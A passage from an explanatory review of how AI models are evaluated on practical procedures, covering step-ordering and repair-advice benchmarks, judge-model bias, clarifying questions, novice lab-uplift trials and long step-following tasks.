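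A newer test, *MATEO* (Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi, 2026), found the same weakness and a fairly effective remedy. People turned 300 Italian recipes into graphs, with an arrow from each step to any step that needs its result. Models then classified pairs of steps as ordered or independent. Without further instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.39 on the independent pairs. (F1 combines the share of independent pairs that a model finds with the share of pairs it labels independent that really are, and a perfect score is 1.) When the model first wrote out what each step required and produced, its score was 0.87.

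Even then, GPT-5.1's answers often changed with the order in which it saw the two steps. Roccabruna and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was right in both orders, and GPT-5.1 was correct on at most 74% of pairs. They could afford to run the model on only a fifth of the test set.

StepBench's ordering test can't measure whether a model knows that two steps can be done in either order, because the model has no way to report this. The graphs suggest a better way to mark the test, which is to accept any order that follows all the arrows, but someone has to draw the arrows first. *VidParse* (2026) takes a shortcut by building graphs from videos of people carrying out a recipe and marking a step as optional if it is absent from some of them. This can mislabel steps, because a person may skip a necessary step by mistake, and a step that appears in every video may just be a habit.

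*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tests models on four-character expressions, each with only one accepted order, so a program can mark the answers fairly. However, the results are weak evidence of whether a model can plan an everyday task such as making dinner.

### What fourteen configurations can support

Writing and judging whole plans is expensive, and Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the cheaper tests could give a useful indication of the result. They ranked the 14 configurations by each test and by plan validity, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

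ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of configurations and d is the difference between a configuration's two ranks. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1. For ordering and plan validity, the squared differences add up to 18, so ρ is 0.96. The other correlations are 0.95 for the last step, 0.93 for the wrong step, 0.89 for the next step and 0.85 for the missing step.

These correlations are high, but they come from only 14 configurations. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.88 to 0.99 for ordering and 0.58 to 0.95 for the missing step. These intervals overlap, so the data don't establish which test is the best predictor. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the configurations as independent, and six of the 14 belong to the Qwen3 family. When Rahmani and colleagues kept only one configuration per model, the last step had a higher correlation than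 ordering.

Much of the agreement probably comes from comparing very strong models with very weak ones, which would produce a correlation between almost any two tests of language ability. Among the seven configurations with the lowest plan validity, the correlation between ordering and validity is only 0.71. The ordering test would therefore be less useful for choosing between two similar small models than the overall correlation suggests.

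The correlations also describe models rather than individual procedures. A model that correctly orders the steps for descaling a kettle may still leave out the rinse when it writes the instructions itself, because the ordering test gave it that step. Rahmani and colleagues make the same distinction and don't claim that passing a test on one procedure guarantees a valid plan for it.

### Procedures published in 2026

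As with How2Bench, a good score could partly reflect memory of the source pages. To check this, Rahmani and colleagues collected 214 procedures from 94 articles created in 2026, after 11 of the 12 models had been released. They couldn't establish whether the twelfth, GPT-5.6 Sol, had finished training by then. They compared the new procedures with old ones from the same categories, adjusting for differences in length.

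Average scores fell by 1.4 points or less for the last step, the missing step and the wrong step. They fell by 8.3 points for ordering, 7.5 for the next step and 16.2 for plan validity. All 14 configurations did worse on these three, and GPT-5.6 Sol's plan validity fell by 15.7 points.

The paper's abstract says the stable results and the similar ranking of models suggest that memorisation has limited influence. That is reasonable for the tests where models choose or spot a step, but it fits the plans less well, and writing instructions is what people mostly ask models to do. The appendix says only that the comparison can't rule memorisation in or out.

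The ordering results look somewhat like an effect of memory. When two steps can be done in either order, a model can't work out by reasoning which one the article put first, but it can recall the order if it was trained on the article. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 20 points lower on the new procedures than on the old ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.1 points lower, but its score on the old ones was already so low that it couldn't fall much further. Scores would also have dropped if the new articles had more exchangeable steps.

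The new tasks may also be harder. Their goals average 7.1 words, compared with 10.6 for the old ones, so they probably give the model less information about what the user wants. Matching the two sets by goal length instead of procedure length didn't shrink the drop in plan validity, which was then 19.7 points. But the old set had only 73 goals of six words or fewer to compare with 99 in the new one. The subjects of the new tasks may also be less familiar to a model. wikiHow had covered most common household tasks long before 2026, so new articles are more likely to deal with obscure tasks or recent products.

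Memorising the articles is unlikely to explain the whole 16.2-point drop. In the How2Bench experiment, deliberately training models on the source pages raised validity by about six points at most. The models and procedures were different, but the comparison suggests that unfamiliar or vaguer tasks account for a good part of the drop.

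## Advice on repairing phones and computers

StepBench gives partial credit, so a model loses few points for swapping two steps. The swap may not matter in a custard recipe, but in repair work it can destroy what someone is trying to save. For example, the owner of a failing hard drive should copy it before trying to repair it, because the repair attempt may make the data unrecoverable.

A benchmark released in June 2026 tested six models on 991 real repair questions from Reddit, 335 about phones and the rest about computers or data recovery. The researchers left out posts that were hard to understand without their pictures. For each question, a repair expert wrote a reference solution, drawing on the five most upvoted comments when they were useful, and a second expert checked it. The researchers translated everything into Bangla by hand, and each model answered every question once in each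 language. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the scores reflect the models available in the first half of 2026.

### Four marks for each answer

The judge was another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. It marked each answer on four criteria, using a separate prompt for each:

- correctness, from 1 to 5: is the answer technically accurate compared with the technician's solution?
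- completeness, from 1 to 5: does it include enough important steps and details to solve the problem?
- practicality, from 1 to 5: could a non-expert realistically follow it?
- safety, 0 or 1: is it unlikely to damage the device or harm the user?

Only the correctness prompt included the technician's solution.

Marking each criterion separately makes sense because an answer can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a phone's battery has swollen. "Stop charging it and take it to a repair shop" is safe and easy to follow, but doesn't explain the repair. Detailed instructions for prying out the battery could be accurate and complete, yet dangerous for someone who has never opened a phone. A correct diagnosis of a broken solder joint isn't very practical for someone who can't solder.

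The benchmark also combines the four marks into an overall score:

(correctness/5 + completeness/5 + practicality/5 + safety) / 4

Dangerous but otherwise perfect answers would score 0.75 under this formula. GPT-5.4's answers to the English phone questions scored about 0.74, so readers can't tell a fairly good adviser from a dangerous one by the overall score alone.

### Phones were the hardest

GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score in every domain and both languages. In English, it scored 0.84 on data recovery, about 0.80 on computers and 0.74 on phones. Phone repair was hardest for nearly every model, and the differences in safety were especially large. The table gives the percentage of English answers that the judge rated safe, calculated from the results for each type of fault.

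| Model | Phones | Computers | Data recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 88 | 96 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 57 | 79 | 85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 22 | 40 | 67 |
| Claude 4.6 | 18 | 47 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 13 | 36 | 66 |

On phones, Claude, Gemini and Qwen stayed below 25% in Bangla too. Claude's English phone answers were the second most complete, averaging 3.9 out of 5, while Llama's were the least complete, at 2.8. Yet the judge rated Llama's answers safe more than twice as often, possibly because answers with less detail leave less room for error.

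When the researchers examined Claude's unsafe answers, they mostly found insufficient warnings, for example about batteries, liquid damage and invasive repairs, so its 18% doesn't mean that the other 82% of its answers would have hurt someone. The instructions may have contributed. The prompt for computer questions, for example, asked for the diagnosis and fix in one concise paragraph, which leaves little room for warnings.

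GPT-5.4's phone repair answers were almost as complete in Bangla as in English (4.3 versus 4.4), but the share rated safe was 47% in Bangla, compared with 75% in English. The model may have left out warnings in Bangla, or the judge may have rated Bangla answers less reliably. Only people who read both languages could determine which explanation is correct.

### Complete by whose standard

The researchers write that GPT-5.4 rarely gave an incomplete answer. Its English answers about phones averaged 4.4 for completeness but only 3.4 for practicality, and those about data recovery averaged 4.8 and 3.8. The researchers attribute the lower practicality scores to long tool lists and advanced procedures that didn't make the safest and most useful next step clear.

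But its correctness scores were even lower, at 3.3 on phones and 3.4 on data recovery. On the judge's scale, a 3 for correctness means an answer is partly accurate but "misses important technical points", and a 5 for completeness means it covers nearly all the important steps. So the same judge rated the answers as nearly complete when it didn't have the technician's solution, but gave scores that indicate important gaps or errors when it did.

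Some answers must have lost correctness marks for wrong statements rather than omissions. But a judge without the technician's solution can easily mark a thorough-looking answer as complete when it isn't, and the correlations between the marks are consistent with this. Across all 11,892 answers, completeness had a rank correlation of 0.57 with practicality but only 0.17 with correctness. Practicality and safety, which the judge also marked without the technician's solution, had a correlation of 0.63.

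### Repairing the disk before copying it

Some of GPT-5.4's low-scoring answers on data recovery recommended risky tools, such as disk-repair utilities, before telling the user to clone the drive. These utilities try to make a damaged file system consistent by changing what is on the disk, which can be the right fix for a healthy disk with corrupted records. On a physically failing disk, though, they alter the only copy of the files and put more strain on the hardware.

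GNU (2026) publishes ddrescue, a free program for copying failing drives. Its manual warns users never to repair a file system on a drive with read or write errors, because they will probably lose even more data. The manual recommends a different order:

1. Leave the drive unmounted, so that the operating system isn't using it.
2. Copy it to a healthy drive or an image file, keeping a log that allows the copying to resume after an interruption.
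3. If the data are very important, make a second copy from the first.
4. Run the repair program on the latest copy.

The program copies the drive's good areas first and returns to the bad ones later, because a damaged drive may stop working at any time. CGSecurity's *DDRescue* also recommends working on a clone.

Before giving any of these commands, a technician would check whether the computer detects the drive and whether the drive has a mechanical fault. The program can't copy a drive that the computer doesn't detect, and one with a mechanical fault may need a specialist laboratory. The researchers found that in its weaker answers, GPT-5.4 recommended software before dealing with physical faults and didn't differentiate enough between solid-state drives, memory cards and encrypted devices.

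An answer that recommends repairing the disk and then cloning it contains both steps in the wrong order, so a judge looking for missing steps has little reason to mark it down. A longer answer can also be worse, because a worried owner will probably start at the top of the list, and every suggestion before the copy is another chance to lose files. "Stop using the drive, copy it, and work only on the copy" would be a poor guide to data recovery, but it would protect the files. GPT-5.4's low-scoring answers on computer repair were also often long checklists full of commands, without the most likely next action or advice to replace a part that wasn't worth repairing.

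The judge rated 96% of GPT-5.4's data-recovery answers safe, so this mistake may be uncommon. But the judge rated safety without access to the technician's solution, so it could have missed some cases.

### Face ID after a new battery

One question in the benchmark was about an iPhone 12 mini whose Face ID had failed after a battery replacement. The owner had also removed and reinstalled the Face ID sensor assembly, and wanted to know how to find the fault. Models often gave incomplete or generic advice on questions like this. Generic advice might be to restart the phone, update it and set up Face ID again, which is harmless but isn't based on the best clue, that someone had just opened the phone.

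A technician would start with the parts the repair disturbed. Apple's repair manual *iPhone 12 mini TrueDepth Camera* tells the repairer to check that the grounding springs are undamaged and the grounding foam hasn't shifted, then align the camera, seat its grounding pin and connect three cables in a set order. The fault could also be in the other half of the phone. According to iFixit's *Why Face ID Not Working After Repair*, the infrared camera and the projector that casts infrared dots on the face are on the body, but the flood illuminator, another infrared light, is on the display.

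The next tests narrow down the faulty part. iPad Rehab's *Can Face ID be Repaired?* suggests taking a selfie to check whether the front camera works. In an iFixit forum thread, *Face ID issues after battery replacement (move a little higher/lower)*, a user put the original battery back, cleaned the connectors and reseated the sensors. Using an old camera, the user then saw that the flood illuminator lit up but the dot projector didn't, so the projector was the most likely fault.

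When a fault appears can also be a clue to its cause. The owner of an iPhone 12 Pro wrote in *Face ID not working after battery repair* that Face ID worked with the new battery installed but stopped once the phone was closed. This suggests that closing the phone moved or pinched something, and makes the battery itself a less likely cause.

The generic answer lacks a sequence of tests and an explanation of what each result means. Listing more possible causes wouldn't supply these, and might lead the owner to reopen the phone several times and risk tearing a cable.

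The researchers suggest that failures like these partly reflect unequal access to knowledge, because Apple controls important tools, software and documentation. There is some truth in this. MacRumors (2022) reported that Apple's stores and authorised service providers would be able to use its diagnostic tool to decide when a phone needed a Face ID repair. According to Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair*, Face ID won't unlock a phone with a replacement Face ID part until Apple's software has calibrated the part. Apple's *About genuine iPhone front cameras* says that only the iPhone 16 and later models can use a front camera from another iPhone. A model can't remove these limits, but it can tell owners about them before they buy a part.

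However, the owner of the iPhone 12 mini had put the original assembly back, and Apple publishes the manual for that. The manual shows the order of the cables in a picture, so a model trained only on the text wouldn't have learned it. But the model could still recommend checking the springs, the alignment and the cables. Apple's control of repair knowledge therefore doesn't excuse most of the omissions in the generic answers.

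### A judge related to the winner

GPT-5.4 mini, which marked the answers, belongs to the same family as GPT-5.4, the winner. The researchers don't report comparing GPT-5.4 mini's marks with people's, and they acknowledge that evaluation by human experts would provide further validation. They read low-scoring answers themselves, but this couldn't reveal bad answers that had received high marks. In How2Bench and StepBench, model judges agreed fairly well with people, but those judges had a reference procedure for every verdict.

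Models used as judges often favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families choose between pairs of answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

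GPT models weren't in that experiment, and the evidence about them is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), most judges gave related models too much credit, and the most severe case was GPT-5 on a coding test. But *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage with GPT-5.4 and Gemini as judges, and GPT-5.4 judged its own descriptions more harshly than Gemini did.

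A bias of this size probably wouldn't explain the 57-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude on phone safety, but it could explain part of GPT-5.4's smaller leads. In English, GPT-5.4 was about 0.3 points ahead of the runner-up on correctness in each domain, but 0.5 to 0.7 points ahead on completeness, where the judge had no technician's solution to rely on. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so would more thorough answers from GPT-5.4. Technicians could help separate the two explanations by marking a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them.

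### Asking before advising

A technician given the Face ID question would probably first ask what message the phone shows and when the problem began. Models in the benchmark could not ask because they had to answer in a single turn, and the prompt for computer questions included the instruction to "work with the information given". Repair advice usually depends on what the owner finds after each step, as with live guidance in a kitchen.

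*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) tested whether asking the user questions improves a model's diagnosis, using 100 electrical, hydraulic and mechanical faults from forum threads. A simulated user answered the questions from the part of the original thread that came before the solution. An automatic evaluator compared each diagnosis with the reported cause and scored it from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 when it answered immediately, 67.5 when it first considered competing explanations, and 72.3 when it could ask up to five questions. New information apparently helped more than further thought about an incomplete description, though the confidence intervals overlap.

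Marozzo and Liò's full method scored 79.2 and asked an average of 5.2 questions, hardly more than the simpler version. It keeps a list of possible causes and looks for a question whose answer would help distinguish between them. For a water pump that sometimes fails to start, the method might ask whether the motor hums. A hum makes it more likely that the motor is getting power, and a worn starting capacitor remains a possible cause. Another method, which explored many branches of reasoning and asked 2.5 questions on average, scored only 61.5, so asking questions doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis.

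Owners' theories about the cause of a problem can also mislead a model. When Marozzo and Liò added a plausible but wrong guess to ten of the problem descriptions, their method adopted the guess in two of them, and its average score fell from 80 to 76. In a small trial, ten technically trained people rated the full method 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for an immediate answer. For time efficiency, they rated the full method 3.0 and the immediate answer 4.8.

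*DQA* (Kapoor, Dundua and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) compared conversational systems on 150 IT-support cases with simulated customers. A system succeeded only if it found every necessary fact, gave every necessary step and avoided a specified mistake, such as repeating something the customer had already tried. A baseline that searched past cases succeeded 41.3% of the time and needed 8.4 turns. A system that also grouped those cases by cause and kept track of the competing explanations succeeded 78.7% of the time and needed 3.9 turns.

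Both studies used simulated users, but real users may tear a cable while checking it or lose patience after the fourth question. Asking questions first can also be a mistake when delay is dangerous. If a drive is clicking, the first reply should tell the owner to switch it off, and the questions can follow.

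## Beginners doing hands-on work with a model's help

The repair benchmark graded advice that nobody had followed. A more direct test gives one group of beginners a model, gives a similar group none, and counts how many in each group finish the job. Phil's coffee attempt involved one person and no comparison group. The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025.

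### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 adults from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with this kind of work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the web and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other 76 had only the web, and the researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on their devices. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The trial then ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

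The five tasks were a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid, three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus), and a final measurement task. Participants received a goal for each task and a stocked laboratory, but no procedure and no technical help from staff. They had to work out what to use and how, and could try as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues loosened some of the criteria after the trial began, but they didn't yet know who was in which group, so they couldn't have deliberately favoured either one.

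The main outcome, chosen in advance, was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in its plain summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

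| Task | With models | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Final measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit is in growing cells, where the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. This difference is significant by the test Hong and colleagues used, but they tested only for a benefit and did so on several tasks, so one positive result is suggestive at most.

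People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weak evidence because only people who complete one step can go on to the next, so an early lead carries through to later steps. A statistical model of how far people got estimated the probability of a benefit at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Another analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished, combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models therefore probably helped beginners to start and make progress, but the trial found no sign that more of them finished.

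### What the trial can rule out

Most predictions made before the trial were higher than the results. The trial's designers had assumed that 19% of participants would finish without models and 40% with them. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected 12% without models and 27% with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines their forecasts.

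The forecasters' two figures imply that models make finishing 2.25 times as likely. With only nine finishers in total, the trial can't exclude that ratio, which lies inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial does exclude the absolute gain of 15 percentage points that the forecasters expected. By a standard approximation, the true difference in completion rates lies between 10 points worse with models and 7 points better.

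The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only 36% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had. Low statistical power can therefore explain why the main result showed no modest benefit, but the trial should still have detected a very large one.

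### Large gains on written tests

Beginners gained much more from models when the job was to answer questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little or no laboratory experience difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with the web alone and some with models as well. Models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong in each group:

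(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) / (p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the accuracy with models and p₀ the accuracy without them. The plain ratio, p₁ / p₀, is about 3.4.

The study had few participants. Ten people without a science background answered the question-based tests over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had a science background and could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each. Still, the groups with models did better than those without on seven of the eight benchmarks. On three of the four benchmarks that experts had also taken, beginners with models beat the experts, who had only the web and 15 to 30 minutes per question.

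Often, though, the models scored higher alone than beginners did with their help. On two of the tests, the best model alone scored 49% and 61%, while beginners with access to models scored 25% and 42%. The advantage of having access to models disappeared on the one benchmark where the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper. People with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%, although the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They suspect that providing the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, much of the models' benefit on other tests may have come from helping people find the right information quickly.

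The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why the gains were so different. The kind of work is a more likely reason. A correct answer from a model is all someone needs on a written test, but in the laboratory they still have to carry out the steps, notice what went wrong and try again.

### Why good answers didn't become finished work

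The evidence only partly supports the obvious explanation, which is that text conveys some skills poorly, such as how to move one's hands or how to tell by eye that something looks unhealthy. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, which fits this explanation. The results for individual tasks don't fit it well. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult for this reason, yet it was the core task that most people completed and the one where models seemed to help most. Models didn't help more people finish assembling DNA, although much of that task is working out at a computer what to use.

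In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Before participants could assemble DNA, they had to choose the right materials and a method that suited those materials. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, 29 of those also used a workable method, and 12 people succeeded.

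This changes how much of the failure one can attribute to poor bench technique. Twelve successes among 56 people is 21%, but twelve among the 29 who found a workable plan is 41%. The second figure may overstate beginners' bench skills somewhat, since people who found a workable plan were probably more capable at the bench too. The reanalysis does not show that models led people to make worse choices. Hong and colleagues found that people with and without models requested correct materials at similar rates and succeeded in about equal numbers. The wrong advice explains why the models gave no advantage on this task, where one might have expected the largest advantage.

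Beginners also have trouble noticing wrong advice. Many of Chang and colleagues' untrained graders missed serious faults even when they had a reference procedure. The laboratory participants could judge the advice only by the result of their own attempt, which might take days to arrive, and the attempt might have failed for some other reason. Between the second and eighth weeks, their confidence in the models fell, while the participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them.

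The way participants used the models may partly explain their failures. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Models also often scored higher than their own users on written tests, which suggests that beginners fail to get the best out of a model, a problem evaluators would call poor elicitation. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This comparison isn't conclusive, because people who are stuck have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit.

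Individual differences seem to have mattered a good deal, with or without a model. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing a virus, about two people in each group would have managed both. Four people with models and five without did so. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that those who did both were generally more capable or more persistent than the others.

The last explanation is that the models are out of date. Participants got GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended, and the best models have improved a lot since then. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that newer models cope better with badly worded prompts. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. That seems likely for the choice of materials, but better advice in a replayed conversation doesn't yet show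 that a model helps people finish the work.

Some evidence of larger effects already exists. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes internal studies at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which beginners with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Some of Hong and colleagues' participants succeeded without a model, however, so measuring a model's effect requires a comparison group. The institute also found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult procedure with a model as with the web alone. This result concerns planning rather than hands-on work, and Zhang and colleagues also found large gains on written work.

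### Tea, sandwiches and mochi

Household tasks take minutes rather than weeks, so it is easier to see what a guide adds to correct instructions. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 12 students to make a cup of tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and do one first-aid task. Each student did every task three times: once with only a brief description of the goal, once with detailed steps on paper, and once with an AI guide in a headset that watched their progress and gave instructions as they went. The order varied, so the researchers could look at first attempts separately.

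On first attempts, people succeeded 20% of the time with only the goal, 29% with the paper instructions and 70% with the guide. The guide was also the slowest method, taking an average of 187 seconds, compared with 144 for the paper instructions and 106 for the goal alone.

The low score for written instructions is surprising, because people had the whole procedure in front of them and still usually failed at tasks like making tea. They made mistakes on 18% of the steps, hardly more than the 16% with the guide. The guide may have prevented the mistakes that mattered most, since it could detect when someone did a step out of order and could interrupt if they took too long. But the gap in success rates may also be partly due to chance. The paper gives percentages without the counts behind them, and its exact figure for written instructions, 28.57%, is what two successes in seven attempts would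 give. If the guide's 70% was seven out of ten, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time.

The study also provides little evidence about whether a model can produce the steps for making tea itself, because it tested the delivery of a known procedure. The guide took its steps from a stored library, and the language model mainly interpreted what people said and put those steps into natural wording.

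Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Tutorial*, also fixed the steps in advance and varied only the pictures. Twenty-four people wearing headsets made a strawberry matcha latte and red-bean mochi, set a dinner table, and arranged a bouquet of artificial flowers. For two tasks, the headset showed stills and clips from YouTube tutorials. For the other two, it showed pictures and videos that a model generated from a view of the person's own table, so that the cups and bowls in the demonstration looked like the ones in front of them.

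Two of the researchers scored the results against a checklist without knowing which kind of picture people had seen. The average was 92.8 out of 100 with generated pictures and 86.6 with the tutorials, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Total time hardly changed, with tasks taking 0.99 times as long with generated pictures (interval 0.91 to 1.08). But people using generated pictures decided about a second sooner that a step was finished, and some described comparing their own table with the picture of the goal.

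Setting the table was an exception, with an average of 84 for generated pictures and 91 for the tutorials. With the generated pictures, 6 of 12 people put the dessert spoon in the right place, compared with 10 of 12 who watched the tutorial. With so few people this could be chance, but Wu and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. By convention, a dessert spoon goes in the same place on any table, so a picture of the person's own table adds little and can show the wrong arrangement.

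The generated pictures contained many errors. Participants reported guidance that seemed wrong or mismatched in 26 of 48 trials with them, and in 21 of 48 with the tutorials. One video showed five balls of dough when the text called for four. In an earlier check on 15 everyday tasks, the researchers found at least one fault in 67 of 86 generated images and in 82 of 90 videos. People still did better work with the pictures on average, although someone grading the pictures alone would probably have advised against using them.

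Grading the instructions can therefore make them seem more or less useful than they are. Whether a fault does harm depends partly on whether the person can recognise it. One participant said it didn't matter that a cup in the pictures gained a second handle, because the real cup was on the table. Another treated the pictures as an exact standard and became nervous whenever their own work didn't match. In the laboratory, beginners had no such easy way to check their choice of materials, and an error that a specialist would have caught at once could make them fail the task.

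### What it costs to have people do the work

Trials with people are slow and expensive. An account by one of the laboratory trial's organisers, published by METR (2026), reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The participants attended an average of 37 sessions each and worked about 22,600 hours in total. By comparison, having GPT-5 judge the whole of How2Bench costs about $15. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run.

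According to METR, finding people who can run a trial and keeping up with new models are harder problems than money. Good benchmarks are also expensive to build, with estimates of $0.4 million for one leading biology test and $2.9 million for another. Four new frontier models came out during this trial, and a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The organiser suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year to check the predictions from cheaper benchmarks, which would be used to test each new model in between.

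A trial also measures the model and its users together, so a poor result doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. To separate the model's effect from the users', researchers need a record of what the model advised and what people did with that advice. The number of people who finished in the laboratory was available in February 2026, but Rodriguez and colleagues didn't show until November how many had been working from a plan that couldn't succeed.

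Everyday procedures are much cheaper to test this way. In Wu and colleagues' study, 24 participants each completed a session of about 75 minutes and received a $30 gift card, for a total of about 30 hours and $720, excluding equipment and the researchers' time. To test how well a validity rate predicts the quality of finished work, a few dozen people could descale kettles or make cake flour by following a sample of answers that a model judge had passed and failed.

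## Following a given procedure to the end

More than half of the laboratory participants who had a workable plan for assembling DNA still failed to assemble it. Models can also fail when given a correct procedure. A model may lack knowledge that the steps require but don't explain, or it may be able to do every step but make a mistake somewhere in a long series. It may also misread what it sees, or fail to make a robot or a program do what it intended. Any of these failures could lead an agent to send a refund to the wrong customer.

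Researchers can largely rule out missing knowledge by writing everything the model needs into the prompt. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, did this with arithmetic. Each problem starts with two numbers, S1 and S2, and every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. In this short example, S1 is 8 and S2 is 7:

1. S3 = S1 + S2, which makes 15
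2. S4 = S3 − S2, which makes 8
3. S5 = S4 − S2, which makes 1
4. S6 = S4 − S2, which also makes 1
5. S7 = S2 + S5, which makes 8

The model gets the steps in the right order, unlike in StepBench's ordering test, and has to follow them and return the last value. Across 15 models and 55,000 problems, the share of correct first answers fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. The models were all open-weight, so these figures don't show how the best commercial models would do.

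### What compounding would predict

As with the pairs of steps in the ordering test, suppose that each step has the same independent chance p of being right and that one mistake ruins the answer. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps then implies that

p = 0.63^(1/5) ≈ 0.912

and over 95 steps the model would succeed with probability

0.912^95 ≈ 0.00015

That is 0.015%, and the observed 20% is about 1,300 times higher.

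Averaging over unequal models can explain nearly all of this difference. If 5 of the 15 models never answered correctly and the other 10 got each step right 98.8% of the time, average accuracy would be 63% on problems with 5 steps and 21% on problems with 95, even though no model's accuracy per step changed. The real models were about that unequal. Five of them averaged below 20% over all problems, with Mistral 7B the lowest at 1.5%, while GPT-OSS-120B was the highest at 60.0%.

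Accuracy was also about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Some products reached 10^190, and the scoring program required a match to three decimal places, so the longest multiplications were not simple arithmetic. But large numbers don't explain the whole decline in accuracy on longer procedures. When every value stayed below 100, accuracy still fell from about 60% on the shortest procedures to 34% on the longest.

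A model can also get a step wrong and still reach the correct answer. In the example, no later step uses S6, so an error there would not change the final answer of 8. Ten of the models showed their working in at least half of their outputs. Seven of those ten reached a correct answer despite a wrong step on 12% to 20% of problems.

### Skipped steps and early answers

For the ten models that usually showed their working, Panda and colleagues measured how far each got before its first mistake. They counted a step as correct if it followed from the model's own earlier values, so one error didn't make all later steps wrong. The share of steps before the first mistake fell from 88.8% in 5-step procedures to 28.4% in 95-step ones.

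The drop from 88.8% to 28.4% is not evidence that each step becomes harder in a long procedure. The lower share still represents more steps, since 28.4% of 95 is 27 and 88.8% of 5 is fewer than five. A model that got 4% of its steps wrong, regardless of the procedure's length, would have shares of about 89% and 25%.

As procedures got longer, skipped steps and wrong or swapped values rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors, though arithmetic slips remained the most common first error throughout. Accuracy also fell when a step could use values from further back. On problems that mixed all four operations, the ten models averaged 32.4% when each step used only the latest result and S2, and 22.1% when it could use results from up to seven steps earlier. So keeping track of values seems to be a separate difficulty from calculating.

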